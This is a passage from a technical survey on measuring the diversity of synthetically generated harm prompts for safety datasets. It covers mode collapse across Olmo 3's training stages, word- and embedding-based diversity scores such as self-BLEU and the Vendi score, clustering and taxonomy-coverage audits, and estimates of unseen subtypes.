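Training usually stops well short of the optimum, so these formulas show the direction of the pressure better than its size. They apply most directly to a generator trained to write prompts. Most generators are general assistants whose training rewarded other tasks, so a preference for phishing over charity fraud would have to carry over from those tasks.

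### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of the separate training stages. It uses Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the versions from each stage along with the training data. It compares 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on contested values. Each model gave 16 answers to every request at a temperature of 0.6.

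The versions belong to three lines that start from one base model. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, which came from just two other models. The Instruct line continued from the first Think version with about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

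Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of meaning as the average cosine distance between answers. The table shows how much each stage changed it, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
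| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended with similar variety but lost it at different stages. DPO removed little from the Think line, which had little left. The first Instruct version regained a median of 40% of the variety that its Think starting point had lost. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that its broader data sources were responsible, but they did not test the number of sources on its own, so the cause remains uncertain.

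After post-training, the average Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 for sets of 16 answers. On stories, it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Both measures use the same embeddings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

#### Meaning narrowed while vocabulary did not

On story writing, the Think line's score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The pattern was similar on other open-ended tasks, but on school mathematics the final Think model used less varied wording than the base model.

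A generator's ability to rephrase a fraud request is therefore weak evidence that it will reach different subtypes.

#### How much of the loss is useful

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct ones. On a test of how well models follow precise instructions, 83% of the fall remained when they counted only correct answers. In mathematics 57% to 64% remained, and in one of the two programming tests less than 10% did. A base model asked for fraud prompts would similarly produce some text that isn't a fraud prompt, and losing that variety would do no harm.

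Post-training also greatly improved the quality of the stories. A judge model rated the Think and Instruct stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models' stories were nearly as varied as the base model's but won only about half of their comparisons with them.

Turning off step-by-step reasoning did not generally restore variety in the Think models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes from the trained weights, not the reasoning format. Summaries were an exception. The final Think model's summaries became about twice as varied without reasoning, though quality dropped sharply on at least one of the three summary tasks.

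GX-Chen and colleagues' formula predicts severe narrowing when reinforcement learning has no KL penalty and training reaches its optimum. Olmo 3's developers used no KL penalty at this stage, yet average variety rose slightly in the Think line and fell only slightly in the Instruct line. On one set of school mathematics problems, however, the same stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct line. The effect evidently depends on the task and on how much variety remains after earlier stages.

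Supervised fine-tuning has no consistent effect on variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model's output less or more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and dataset. Together with the Olmo 3 results, this suggests that the range of example answers probably affects variety. A generator trained on a narrow set of examples may already produce a narrow range of prompts before anyone rates its output.

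### Larger models and narrower stories

More powerful generators might have learned more subtypes and so produce more of them. Springer and colleagues tested a version of this idea on harmless stories generated by models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. At each size, they compared the base model with its released instruction-following version.

A judge model gave every story one-word labels for eight features, such as location, genre and the main character's name. Springer and colleagues then calculated the entropy of the labels, which is −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is the share of stories with each label. Entropy is zero if all stories have the same label and highest if all labels are equally common. This measure ignores phrasing, so it is closer to a count of subtypes than most scores based on wording are.

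Entropy rose with size in base models but fell in instruction-following models, so the gap between the two widened. The decline mostly persisted when the researchers asked for several different stories in one reply or had the model brainstorm ideas first, although Llama's entropy stayed roughly constant when it wrote several stories at once.

Springer and colleagues think that larger models reproduce the narrow range of meanings in post-training data more closely. In their own training runs, models wrote less varied stories when they fitted the post-training data better or were trained on more examples. They then tried a method that labels the meaning of each document and prevents post-training from changing how often the model picks each label. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the post-trained and base models. That result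 is stronger evidence for their explanation than the correlation with size, because it comes from changing the suspected cause.

Stories may be a poor guide to harmful text on this point. Ma and colleagues found that more capable models tended to score higher for variety on harmful texts, though their measure also counted variety in wording. A developer therefore has no firm reason to expect a larger generator to cover more or fewer subtypes of fraud.

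### Tracing a stock story to its training data

If a generator copied the proportions in its training data, a developer could predict which subtypes it would produce most often by counting examples of each in that data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno tried to trace a repeated story this way. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five short requests such as "Write a story."

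Of the stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, including "Elias," "lighthouse" and "clockmaker." More than half contained "lighthouse." The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four model families with open data. The words were rare in the pre-training text. Among 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (3.9%) contained at least one of them. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% among the preferred answers used for DPO, and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. These figures overstate the number of lighthouse stories, because the word list also includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor."

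The result is hard to explain with a simple version of the typicality account. Sharpening a base model's probabilities should favor what was already common, but Elias was uncommon in the base model's training text. Imitating the post-training examples doesn't explain it well either, since more than 96% of the stories there contained none of the 11 words. The rising share in the later stages suggests that preference training and reinforcement learning amplified a small group of examples. To confirm this, someone would have to retrain the model without the 3,053 stories and see whether Elias disappeared.

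The pattern extends well beyond those four models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. Under ordinary requests, two randomly chosen characters from the same model shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. The favorite names varied with the model and the language, and turning on a model's reasoning mode made no difference. When the researchers banned the familiar names, the models repeated new ones.

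If harm prompts behave the same way, the subtypes a generator repeats most may not be the most common crimes or the most frequent in its training text. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models toward the least objectionable stories, because many others in the data contain adult material or copyrighted characters. Post-training could similarly steer a generator toward the mildest or most familiar kinds of fraud, but the story experiments did not test this.

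## Which diversity scores reveal collapse?

A diversity score reduces the variety of a set of texts to one number. Scores that compare words reveal repeated phrasing, while scores that compare embeddings come closer to revealing repeated subtypes. None of them shows which subtypes are missing, and several can rise for reasons unrelated to the range of harms.

### Comparing words

The simplest score is distinct-*n*. It uses *n*-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words:

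distinct-*n* = number of different *n*-grams / total number of *n*-grams

The score falls when prompts reuse phrases, for example when most of them open with the same five words. It pools the *n*-grams from the whole set, so it doesn't show whether the repetition occurs within a few long prompts or across many.

The self-BLEU score from the red-teaming experiment is based on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that rises with the share of a text's *n*-grams that also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the set as the references and averages the results over all *N* texts:

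self-BLEU = (1/*N*) Σᵢ BLEU(*y*ᵢ, all other texts)

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives this version. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares word-based scores, instead applies BLEU to one pair of texts at a time. The two versions can give different values for the same prompts. Self-BLEU is also slow. The 2024 paper estimated that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

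The compression ratio is much faster:

compression ratio = size of the combined text / size after compression

Gzip and similar programs replace a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size). In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, this ratio correlated strongly with most other word-based scores but only weakly with self-BLEU. Replacing each word with its part of speech before compression reveals repeated sentence structures. The order of the prompts also affects the ratio, because gzip only matches repeats within the preceding 32 kilobytes. Some papers, including *SPA* (2026), invert the ratio, so lower values mean more repetition.

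None of these scores detects repeated meaning. Suppose someone asks what they missed at the start of a film and gets the replies "Not much happened," "You missed very little" and "It was rather dull." All 11 words are different, so distinct-1 has its maximum value of 1 and self-BLEU measures no overlap, even though the replies mean much the same. Tevet and Berant (2020) use a similar example in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. Olmo 3's stories showed a similar gap between variety in vocabulary and variety in meaning.

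### Averaging distances between embeddings

Embeddings should place the three film replies close together. The usual score is the mean pairwise cosine distance, the measure behind the Olmo 3 results:

mean distance = 1 − [2 / (*N*(*N* − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of text *i*. The score falls when all the texts have similar meanings. But because it is an average, it can stay high when the texts form a few tight groups that are far apart.

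Mean pairwise distance can be the same for a set that repeats two prompts and a set with no repeats. Suppose a set of 1,000 prompts contains only two distinct prompts, each repeated 500 times, with a similarity of 0 to each other. About half of all pairs have a distance of 0 and the other half a distance of 1, so the mean is 0.50. The mean is also 0.50 for 1,000 different prompts in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5.

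The mean distance to the nearest neighbor separates these cases:

nearest-neighbor distance = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ [1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)]

The score is 0 for the two groups and 0.50 for the 1,000 different prompts. However, it would also be 0 for a set of 500 unrelated prompts that each appear twice, because it detects close copies but doesn't measure how wide a range the set covers.

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, therefore measured both scales, using the mean distance across a whole dataset and the mean distance within groups of 10 nearest neighbors. Drawing requirements from all levels of a taxonomy was crucial for increasing the dataset-wide distance, while having the model turn those requirements into varied, more complex instructions increased the distance between neighbors.

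### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced the score that Karouzos and colleagues used to estimate the number of distinct answers in a set. It takes a table *K* of the similarities between all pairs of texts, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself, and divides every entry by *N*. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, λ₁ to λ_N, add up to 1. Each can be understood as the weight of one independent direction in which the texts vary. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

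Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0

For three identical prompts and one unrelated prompt, the similarities are:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing by 4 gives one eigenvalue of 3/4 for the three identical prompts, one of 1/4 for the unrelated prompt, and two of 0. The entropy is −(3/4 ln 3/4 + 1/4 ln 1/4), or about 0.56. Its exponential, the score, is about 1.75, so the set is as diverse as 1.75 unrelated prompts. Four unrelated prompts would score 4, because each eigenvalue would be 1/4, and four identical prompts would score 1.

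The two groups of 500 identical prompts together have a Vendi score of 2. The set in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 has the same mean distance but a Vendi score of about 63.

Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this kind among computer programs that design molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last on the Vendi score. Its output included several clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

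*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of the score with different orders, which set how much weight rare items get. The paper recommends small orders, between 0.1 and 0.5, for measuring diversity because they are more sensitive to rare items. It recommends the infinite order, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, for detecting duplicates. With that order, the set with three identical prompts would score 1 / (3/4), or about 1.33. A small order suits a developer who cares about rare subtypes such as charity fraud.

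The Vendi score needs no list of subtypes, so it can miss collapse onto a single subtype. Varied scenarios or tones can raise the score even if every prompt concerns phishing.

### Testing the scores on paraphrases

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 diversity scores on sentences that had to combine a few everyday concepts. In one example, the concepts were a couple, a dog, a park, walking and taking. One set of four sentences described somewhat different situations, including a couple who left their dog at home. The other set only reworded a scene of a couple walking their dog in the park.

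The paper's lexical diversity score, 1 minus Self-BLEU, was higher for the paraphrases (0.593) than for the different situations (0.486), where higher means more varied. The ranking reversed with an embedding-based Vendi score, which was 1.92 for the paraphrases and 2.69 for the different situations.

The researchers then made controlled changes to sets of four sentences written by GPT-4-turbo. The table shows average scores, with all except the Vendi score multiplied by 100. Higher values mean more variety.

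| Score | Original four sentences | Two sentences, each with one paraphrase | One sentence with two paraphrases, plus another sentence | Original sentences with words shuffled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 − self-BLEU (up to three words) | 79.5 | 64.2 | 63.3 | 96.8 |
| Distinct-4 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 89.9 | 99.9 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 26.8 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 27.6 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 20.1 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
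| Vendi score on embeddings | 2.01 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 2.04 |

When two paraphrases replaced two of the four original sentences, distinct-4 fell by only 2%, while the mean distance fell by a quarter and the nearest-neighbor distance by 85%. But the nearest-neighbor distance was higher when three of the four sentences shared one meaning, because the fourth had no close neighbor. A developer who used only the nearest-neighbor distance could mistake one large cluster with a few outliers for greater variety.

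Shuffling the words raised every score, though it added no ideas. The effect was large for self-BLEU and small for the embedding-based scores.

### What else changes the scores

**Text length.** Longer texts reuse more words even when nothing is wrong. If a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, then 1,000 draws contain about 952 different words, which gives a distinct-1 of 0.95. With 10,000 draws, the score falls to 0.63. An adjusted version divides the number of different *n*-grams, *U*, by the number expected from *T* random draws:

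adjusted distinct-*n* = *U* / {*V* [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*T*]}

Karouzos and colleagues set *V* to the size of the model's vocabulary, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* raises that size to the power *n*. The second choice makes *V* so large for phrases of two or more words that the adjustment has almost no effect on ordinary datasets.

Length can also change which dataset appears most varied. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, the instruction dataset Dolly had the best compression ratio of five datasets, at 2.58, and Open Assistant came third at 2.89. Once the researchers controlled for length, Open Assistant came first at 2.37 and Dolly third at 2.83.

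The usual remedy is to cut all texts to the same length. *SPA* discards texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) also shortens texts when scoring training data for safety detectors, but calls this only a partial correction. Many harm prompts are shorter than 100 words and would need a lower limit. Cutting also removes the endings, so it exaggerates repetition if the generator varies its prompts mainly toward the end.

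**Sample size.** Larger sets have more chances to repeat a phrase, which lowers distinct-*n* and can raise self-BLEU. The nearest-neighbor distance tends to shrink as more prompts fill the same space. The Vendi score can grow instead. If every pair of prompts has a similarity of 0.5, the score is about 19 for 100 prompts and 63 for 1,000, while the mean pairwise distance stays at 0.50. To compare datasets fairly, a developer should draw random samples of the same size from each and repeat the draw several times.

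An embedding model can make every set of texts look narrow by giving nearly all texts high similarities, or varied by exaggerating small differences. Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model from Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, so a mean distance of 0.20 in one paper isn't equivalent to 0.20 in the other.

Prompts within a harm category add to the problem because they share words and a purpose. Suppose four prompts about four kinds of fraud have pairwise similarities of 0.7. That is about the median for answers with different ideas in the correction to *Artificial Hivemind*. Their Vendi score is about 2.2, even though they cover four subtypes. If three of them were identical and the fourth had a similarity of 0.7 to them, the score would be 1.4. The shared vocabulary therefore narrows the gap between the scores of a varied set and a collapsed one, and the score no longer approximates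 the number of subtypes.

**Off-topic prompts.** A generator's failures can make a dataset look more varied. In the earlier example with three identical prompts, the Vendi score is still 1.75 if the fourth is a refusal or a recipe request. Friedman and Dieng warn that even random noise can score highly, and they recommend pairing the score with a quality measure. In tests by Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, deliberately nonsensical sentences raised the mean distance from 26.8 to 42.0. Developers should therefore remove refusals, garbled text and prompts from other categories before calculating any score.

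### Agreement with human judgment

Tevet and Berant tested whether diversity scores could distinguish varied content from varied wording. Crowd workers wrote five responses with different content, then chose one and reworded it five times. For each of three tasks, the researchers collected 100 sets of each kind and correlated every score with whether a set's content varied. Other workers rated the diversity of the same sets from 1 to 5.

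| Score | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word openings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distinct-*n* | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mean distance between sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings beat distinct-*n* on every task but did not match people. Newer embedding models may have closed some of that gap.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala had GPT-4o judge which of two sets was more varied. Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o in 48% to 53% of cases, about as often as guessing would. The Vendi score's agreement depended on what its formula compared. It agreed in 73% to 81% of cases with embeddings, but only 49% to 58% when the same formula used shared *n*-grams.

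Word-based scores probably work better on a carefully filtered dataset than these results suggest. Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o in 67% to 74% of cases on well-formed sentences, but in only 28% to 40% on nonsensical or shuffled sentences, which GPT-4o was told not to treat as truly diverse. On a second dataset, self-BLEU did about as well as the embedding-based scores.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. Five trained annotators agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average, but agreed only moderately with one another. Tevet and Berant found that people give varied sets lower diversity ratings when the texts are poor, and that they struggle to judge more than 10 texts at once. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that the same bias may have affected its human evaluation. People rated a method with very poor stories lower for diversity, relative to the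 other methods, than the automatic score did. In that study, cosine distance matched the human ranking of three methods less well than the paper's own diversity measure did.

Diversity scores are more dependable for comparing generation methods than for judging a single set. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), scores from a judge model, embeddings and *n*-grams largely agreed on which methods produced more varied creative writing, but agreed less on individual sets of ten responses. The *n*-gram scores were already close to their maximum for sets the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5, while the embedding distance kept rising up to a rating of 5. The *n*-gram scores may therefore detect severe repetition but fail to distinguish moderately varied sets from highly varied ones.

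None of these validation studies used harm prompts, so their agreement rates may not hold within a category such as fraud.

### Scoring one category against a reference set

The Vendi score shows how strongly a whole-dataset score can hide collapse within one category. For categories with no similarity to one another, Friedman and Dieng prove that

Vendi(all) = exp(*H*) × Πᵢ Vendi(category *i*)^*p*ᵢ

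where *p*ᵢ is each category's share of the prompts and *H* is the entropy of those shares. With ten equally large categories that each score 20, the dataset scores 200. If all the fraud prompts became identical, fraud's score would fall from 20 to 1, a drop of 95%, but the dataset's score would fall only to about 148. Developers should therefore score each category separately.

A category's score also needs a reference for comparison, because a mean distance of 0.25 might be low for general conversation but high for invoice fraud. One useful reference is a set of human-written prompts that covers many known subtypes of the same category. Another is a deliberately narrow set, such as prompts about phishing alone, which shows how a collapsed set scores with the same embedding model. The generated set and both reference sets should have the same number of prompts and similar prompt lengths.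 If the generated fraud prompts score close to the phishing-only set, the developer has good reason to suspect collapse.

*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) offers modest support for measuring diversity against human-written references. In its tests, the correlation between distinct-*n* and human ratings of diversity ranged from −0.13 to 0.02. Scores that measured how well a system's replies matched several human replies correlated better but still weakly, at 0.17 to 0.21.

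Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, made a similar comparison for harmful text. They generated 3,000 harmful comments with each of several models and compared the comments' embeddings with those of existing human-curated datasets of hate speech, abuse and trolling. They report that the synthetic comments were about as diverse as the curated ones. However, the models were responding to Reddit threads on many subjects, so some of the distance between embeddings may reflect the threads' topics rather than different kinds of harm.

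Even a score that matches the reference doesn't show that a dataset covers the category. Davidson and colleagues found that real datasets sometimes had higher embedding distances than their synthetic ones, but almost always covered less of the subject when a model assigned each item to a taxonomy. A model also generated the taxonomies, which may have favored the synthetic data.

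## How do clustering and coverage counts show which subtypes are missing?

A low diversity score can show that a set of fraud prompts is narrow, but not that it lacks charity fraud. To find such gaps, a developer has to sort the prompts into subtypes and count the prompts in each. Clustering software can sort them without a prepared list, but it finds only subtypes already in the data. Comparing the prompts with a taxonomy can reveal absent subtypes if the taxonomy includes them.

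### Grouping the prompts with k-means

A cluster audit starts with the prompts from one harm category. The developer removes refusals and garbled text, then converts each remaining prompt to an embedding. Some researchers then reduce the embeddings from hundreds of dimensions to a few with UMAP, a program designed to keep neighboring texts close together. This makes groups easier to plot but discards information. UMAP also includes random steps, and *PsychoSafe* (2026), which grouped the category labels of safety datasets this way, warns that cluster assignments are not fully repeatable.

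K-means is a simple and common clustering method. The developer chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the program places *k* starting centers among the embeddings. It assigns each prompt to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its prompts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the prompts and their centers.

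Minimizing total distance works against rare subtypes. In the invented fraud dataset of 1,000 prompts, setting *k* to 20 might not recover the 20 subtypes. Splitting 300 phishing prompts by scenario may reduce the total distance more than giving four charity-fraud prompts their own cluster. The charity-fraud prompts could then end up in a cluster about investment fraud.

Developers often choose *k* with the silhouette score. For each prompt *i*, *a*(*i*) is the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster, and *b*(*i*) is the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster:

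silhouette(*i*) = [*b*(*i*) − *a*(*i*)] / max[*a*(*i*), *b*(*i*)]

A value near 1 means the prompt fits its cluster well, and a value near 0 means it lies between two clusters. The developer tries several values of *k* and keeps the one with the highest average. When Bennion and colleagues compared five safety benchmarks, the average peaked at 0.455 with six clusters. Another common test, based on the point where extra clusters stop helping much, gave five. Both tests tend to favor broad, clearly separated groups, so they may produce too few clusters to distinguish one kind of fraud from another.

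### Grouping the prompts with HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for regions where prompts are densely packed, so the developer doesn't choose the number of clusters. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, explain how it works. The program first finds each prompt's core distance, which is the distance to, for example, its fifth-nearest neighbor. It then replaces the distance *d* between any two prompts with

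mutual reachability distance(*a*, *b*) = max[core(*a*), core(*b*), *d*(*a*, *b*)]

This moves isolated prompts further from all the others. The program links the closest prompts first and continues until all are connected, which produces a tree of groups within groups.

The developer sets a minimum cluster size. The program starts at the top of the tree and checks each place where a group splits. If one part is smaller than the minimum, its prompts drop out of the group. If both parts are large enough, they become separate clusters. The program then selects the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities and labels the remaining prompts "noise."

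K-means puts every prompt in a cluster, even when the data has no clear groups. McInnes and Healy prefer density-based methods for exploring unfamiliar data, partly because these can leave points unassigned. But the unassigned points may include rare subtypes. For example, if the minimum cluster size is 5, four charity-fraud prompts can't form a cluster of their own.

### Reading, naming and counting the clusters

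Clustering software returns unnamed groups, so a person or a language model has to read samples from each one to name it. Bennion and colleagues took four prompts per cluster and had GPT-4 choose labels from an existing taxonomy. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a system for studying how people use AI, uses a model to write a title and summary for each cluster from sample conversations, then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The samples should include prompts from the edge of each cluster, because those near the center are the most typical and can make a mixed cluster look uniform.

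Clusters can reflect features other than the kind of harm. In the comparison by Bennion and colleagues, GretelAI and WildGuardMix each concentrated on one subject, but their prompts were also much longer, with medians above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other benchmarks. Some of the separation may therefore come from length or style. Similarly, one cluster of fraud prompts could contain all those written as emails, whatever the type of fraud.

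After naming the clusters, the developer merges those that cover the same subtype and calculates each subtype's share of the prompts. The largest clusters need a closer look because a cluster of 300 prompts may contain one subtype in many scenarios, several subtypes that the embedding model fails to separate, or close copies of a few prompts. Clustering those prompts again can help. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) applied k-means to a whole set of harm scenarios and then within each cluster.

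The developer should also read the outliers. Some will be refusals or off-topic text, but others may be the only examples of a rare subtype. In the fraud example, the ten rarest subtypes together account for 40 of the 1,000 prompts, so deleting everything HDBSCAN labels as noise could remove half the subtypes from the dataset.

### Why the number of clusters is unreliable

The number of clusters depends heavily on the clustering settings, so it is not a reliable count of subtypes. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) compares plain repeated prompting with its own method, which keeps a record of earlier ideas and adjusts the instructions. The models generated 1,000 candidate ideas for sustainable packaging in each run. The table shows the average number of HDBSCAN clusters over three runs.

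| Minimum cluster size | Plain prompting | Lingo and Chhajer's method |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 32.7 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 17.7 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Lingo and Chhajer's method produced about 60% more clusters than plain prompting when the minimum cluster size was 5, but plain prompting produced about 66% more when the minimum was 3. They think the smaller minimum split the repetitive output of plain prompting into many small groups.

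Counting dense groups can understate a dataset's variety, because three near-copies of one idea can form a cluster while an idea unlike any other counts as noise. A dataset with one prompt for each of 1,000 very different subtypes might have no clusters.

The counts also varied between runs. With a minimum cluster size of 5, three runs of plain prompting produced 2, 14 and 17 clusters, while the other method produced 18, 18 and 17. In one plain run, the count rose from 2 after 50 batches to 8 after 100, then fell to 2 after 200, even though no ideas had disappeared. New ideas can fill the space between two clusters and merge them. A developer should therefore repeat the clustering with several settings and trust only the subtypes that people can recognize in the prompts.

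### Checking the prompts against a taxonomy

A subtype with no prompts can't form a cluster or appear among the outliers. A developer could read every fraud prompt and still not notice that none is about grant fraud. Assigning each prompt to an entry in a fixed taxonomy solves this, because missing subtypes show up as entries with no prompts.

The list needs to be fixed because a generator that invents its own labels produces too many. When Lingo and Chhajer let the generator name a category for each idea, it used 707 different labels for 950 ideas. Similar ideas often received differently worded labels, so almost every category looked underrepresented. But writing a fixed list requires knowledge of the subject. *SynAE* (2026), which presents a framework for judging synthetic test data, describes a similar tradeoff. The Vendi score works with any content but is harder to interpret, while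 attribute counts are easier to interpret but require the user to specify the attributes.

Davidson and colleagues use a fixed taxonomy in Simula, their framework for generating and evaluating data. A language model receives the full taxonomy with each item and links the item to the most relevant entry. They then calculate level ratio coverage for each level of the tree:

level ratio coverage = different entries with at least one item / all entries at that level

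Suppose a fraud taxonomy has four branches and a total of 20 subtypes. A dataset with prompts in every branch but only 10 subtypes covers 100% of the branches and 50% of the subtypes. Reporting only branch coverage would hide the missing subtypes.

#### When coverage and embedding scores disagree

Davidson and colleagues found that real data could have higher embedding distances than synthetic data but lower coverage. They compared samples of 1,000 items from subjects such as cybersecurity, law and school mathematics. The full Simula system's advantage in coverage was clearest at the deeper levels of the taxonomy.

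Clustering and coverage counts measure different kinds of variety. A thousand varied phishing prompts cover only one of the 20 fraud subtypes, while 20 prompts from one template could cover all of them despite being similar.

However, the comparison favored Simula, which had drawn its items' topics from the same taxonomies used to measure coverage. Its high coverage therefore partly reflects that it followed its own taxonomies. A fair test of a generator would need a taxonomy from another source, such as an official classification of fraud offenses.

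#### What the taxonomy leaves out

A dataset can cover every entry in a taxonomy and still have gaps if the taxonomy is incomplete. When Davidson and colleagues had a model generate a taxonomy of harmful online content, the result included about 75% of the concepts in an expert version, so a dataset built to cover it could miss the other quarter.

An "other" option can expose some of these omissions. Xie and colleagues included one when they used GPT-4 to sort earlier safety datasets, then revised their categories using the prompts it labeled "other." Bennion and colleagues also allowed "other," but their model never chose it, so an empty "other" entry is weak evidence that a taxonomy is complete. Clustering can also help, since a cluster that matches no entry suggests a missing subtype.

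An entry counts as covered even if it has only one prompt, but a single example may be of little use for training. A developer can instead count only the entries that reach a chosen minimum number of prompts. In the fraud example, 1,000 prompts would probably include all 20 subtypes, but only about ten subtypes would have at least 10 prompts.

### The effective number of subtypes

The effective number of subtypes summarizes how unevenly the prompts are spread. If *q*ᵢ is the share of prompts about subtype *i*, the version based on Shannon entropy is

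effective number (Shannon) = exp(−Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ)

In the fraud example, the top three subtypes contribute about 1.03 to the entropy, the middle seven 0.74 and the last ten 0.22. The total is 1.99, and exp(1.99) is about 7.3, so the dataset is as diverse as one with about seven equally common subtypes, even though it contains 20. The Vendi score would give the same result if prompts had a similarity of 1 within a subtype and 0 between subtypes.

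The inverse Simpson version gives common subtypes more weight:

effective number (inverse Simpson) = 1 / Σᵢ *q*ᵢ²

The sum of the squared shares is the probability that two prompts drawn at random, with replacement, concern the same subtype. Here it is 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 7 × 0.03² + 10 × 0.004², or about 0.199. Its inverse is about 5.0, which means that two prompts from this set match about as often as two prompts from a set with five equally common subtypes.

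Neither version is very sensitive to the loss of rare subtypes. The next table shows what happens if the ten rarest kinds of fraud disappear and the others keep their relative proportions.

| Measure | Even spread over 20 subtypes | Original uneven mix | Ten rarest subtypes removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Effective number (Shannon) | 20 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Effective number (inverse Simpson) | 20 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

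Coverage falls by half, while the inverse Simpson number falls by only about 8%. But coverage is the same for the even and uneven mixes, so a developer needs both measures, along with the list of empty entries.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish three components of diversity: the number of categories present (variety), how evenly the items are spread across them (balance), and how different the categories are (disparity). They tested 21 embedding-based scores on sets of 10,000 items, either simulated points or texts on Wikipedia topics, changing one component at a time. Several scores outperformed the popular mean pairwise distance on all three components, and Graph Entropy did best overall.

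Once a developer has assigned prompts to subtypes, coverage measures variety directly, and the effective number combines variety with balance. Neither measures disparity, which is how different the subtypes are from one another. If a taxonomy divided phishing into ten leaves by type of message, a dataset containing only phishing prompts could fill all ten.

### Estimating how many subtypes remain unseen

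Sometimes no trustworthy taxonomy exists, or the developer has labeled only a small sample. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) illustrates the problem with a study that treated Shakespeare's words as species. His known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. The large number of rare words suggests that he knew many others he never used.

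Let *f*₁ be the number of subtypes that appear exactly once among *n* prompts, and *f*₂ the number that appear exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimate is

probability that the next prompt is from an unseen subtype ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of subtypes from *S*, the number already seen:

Chao1 = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

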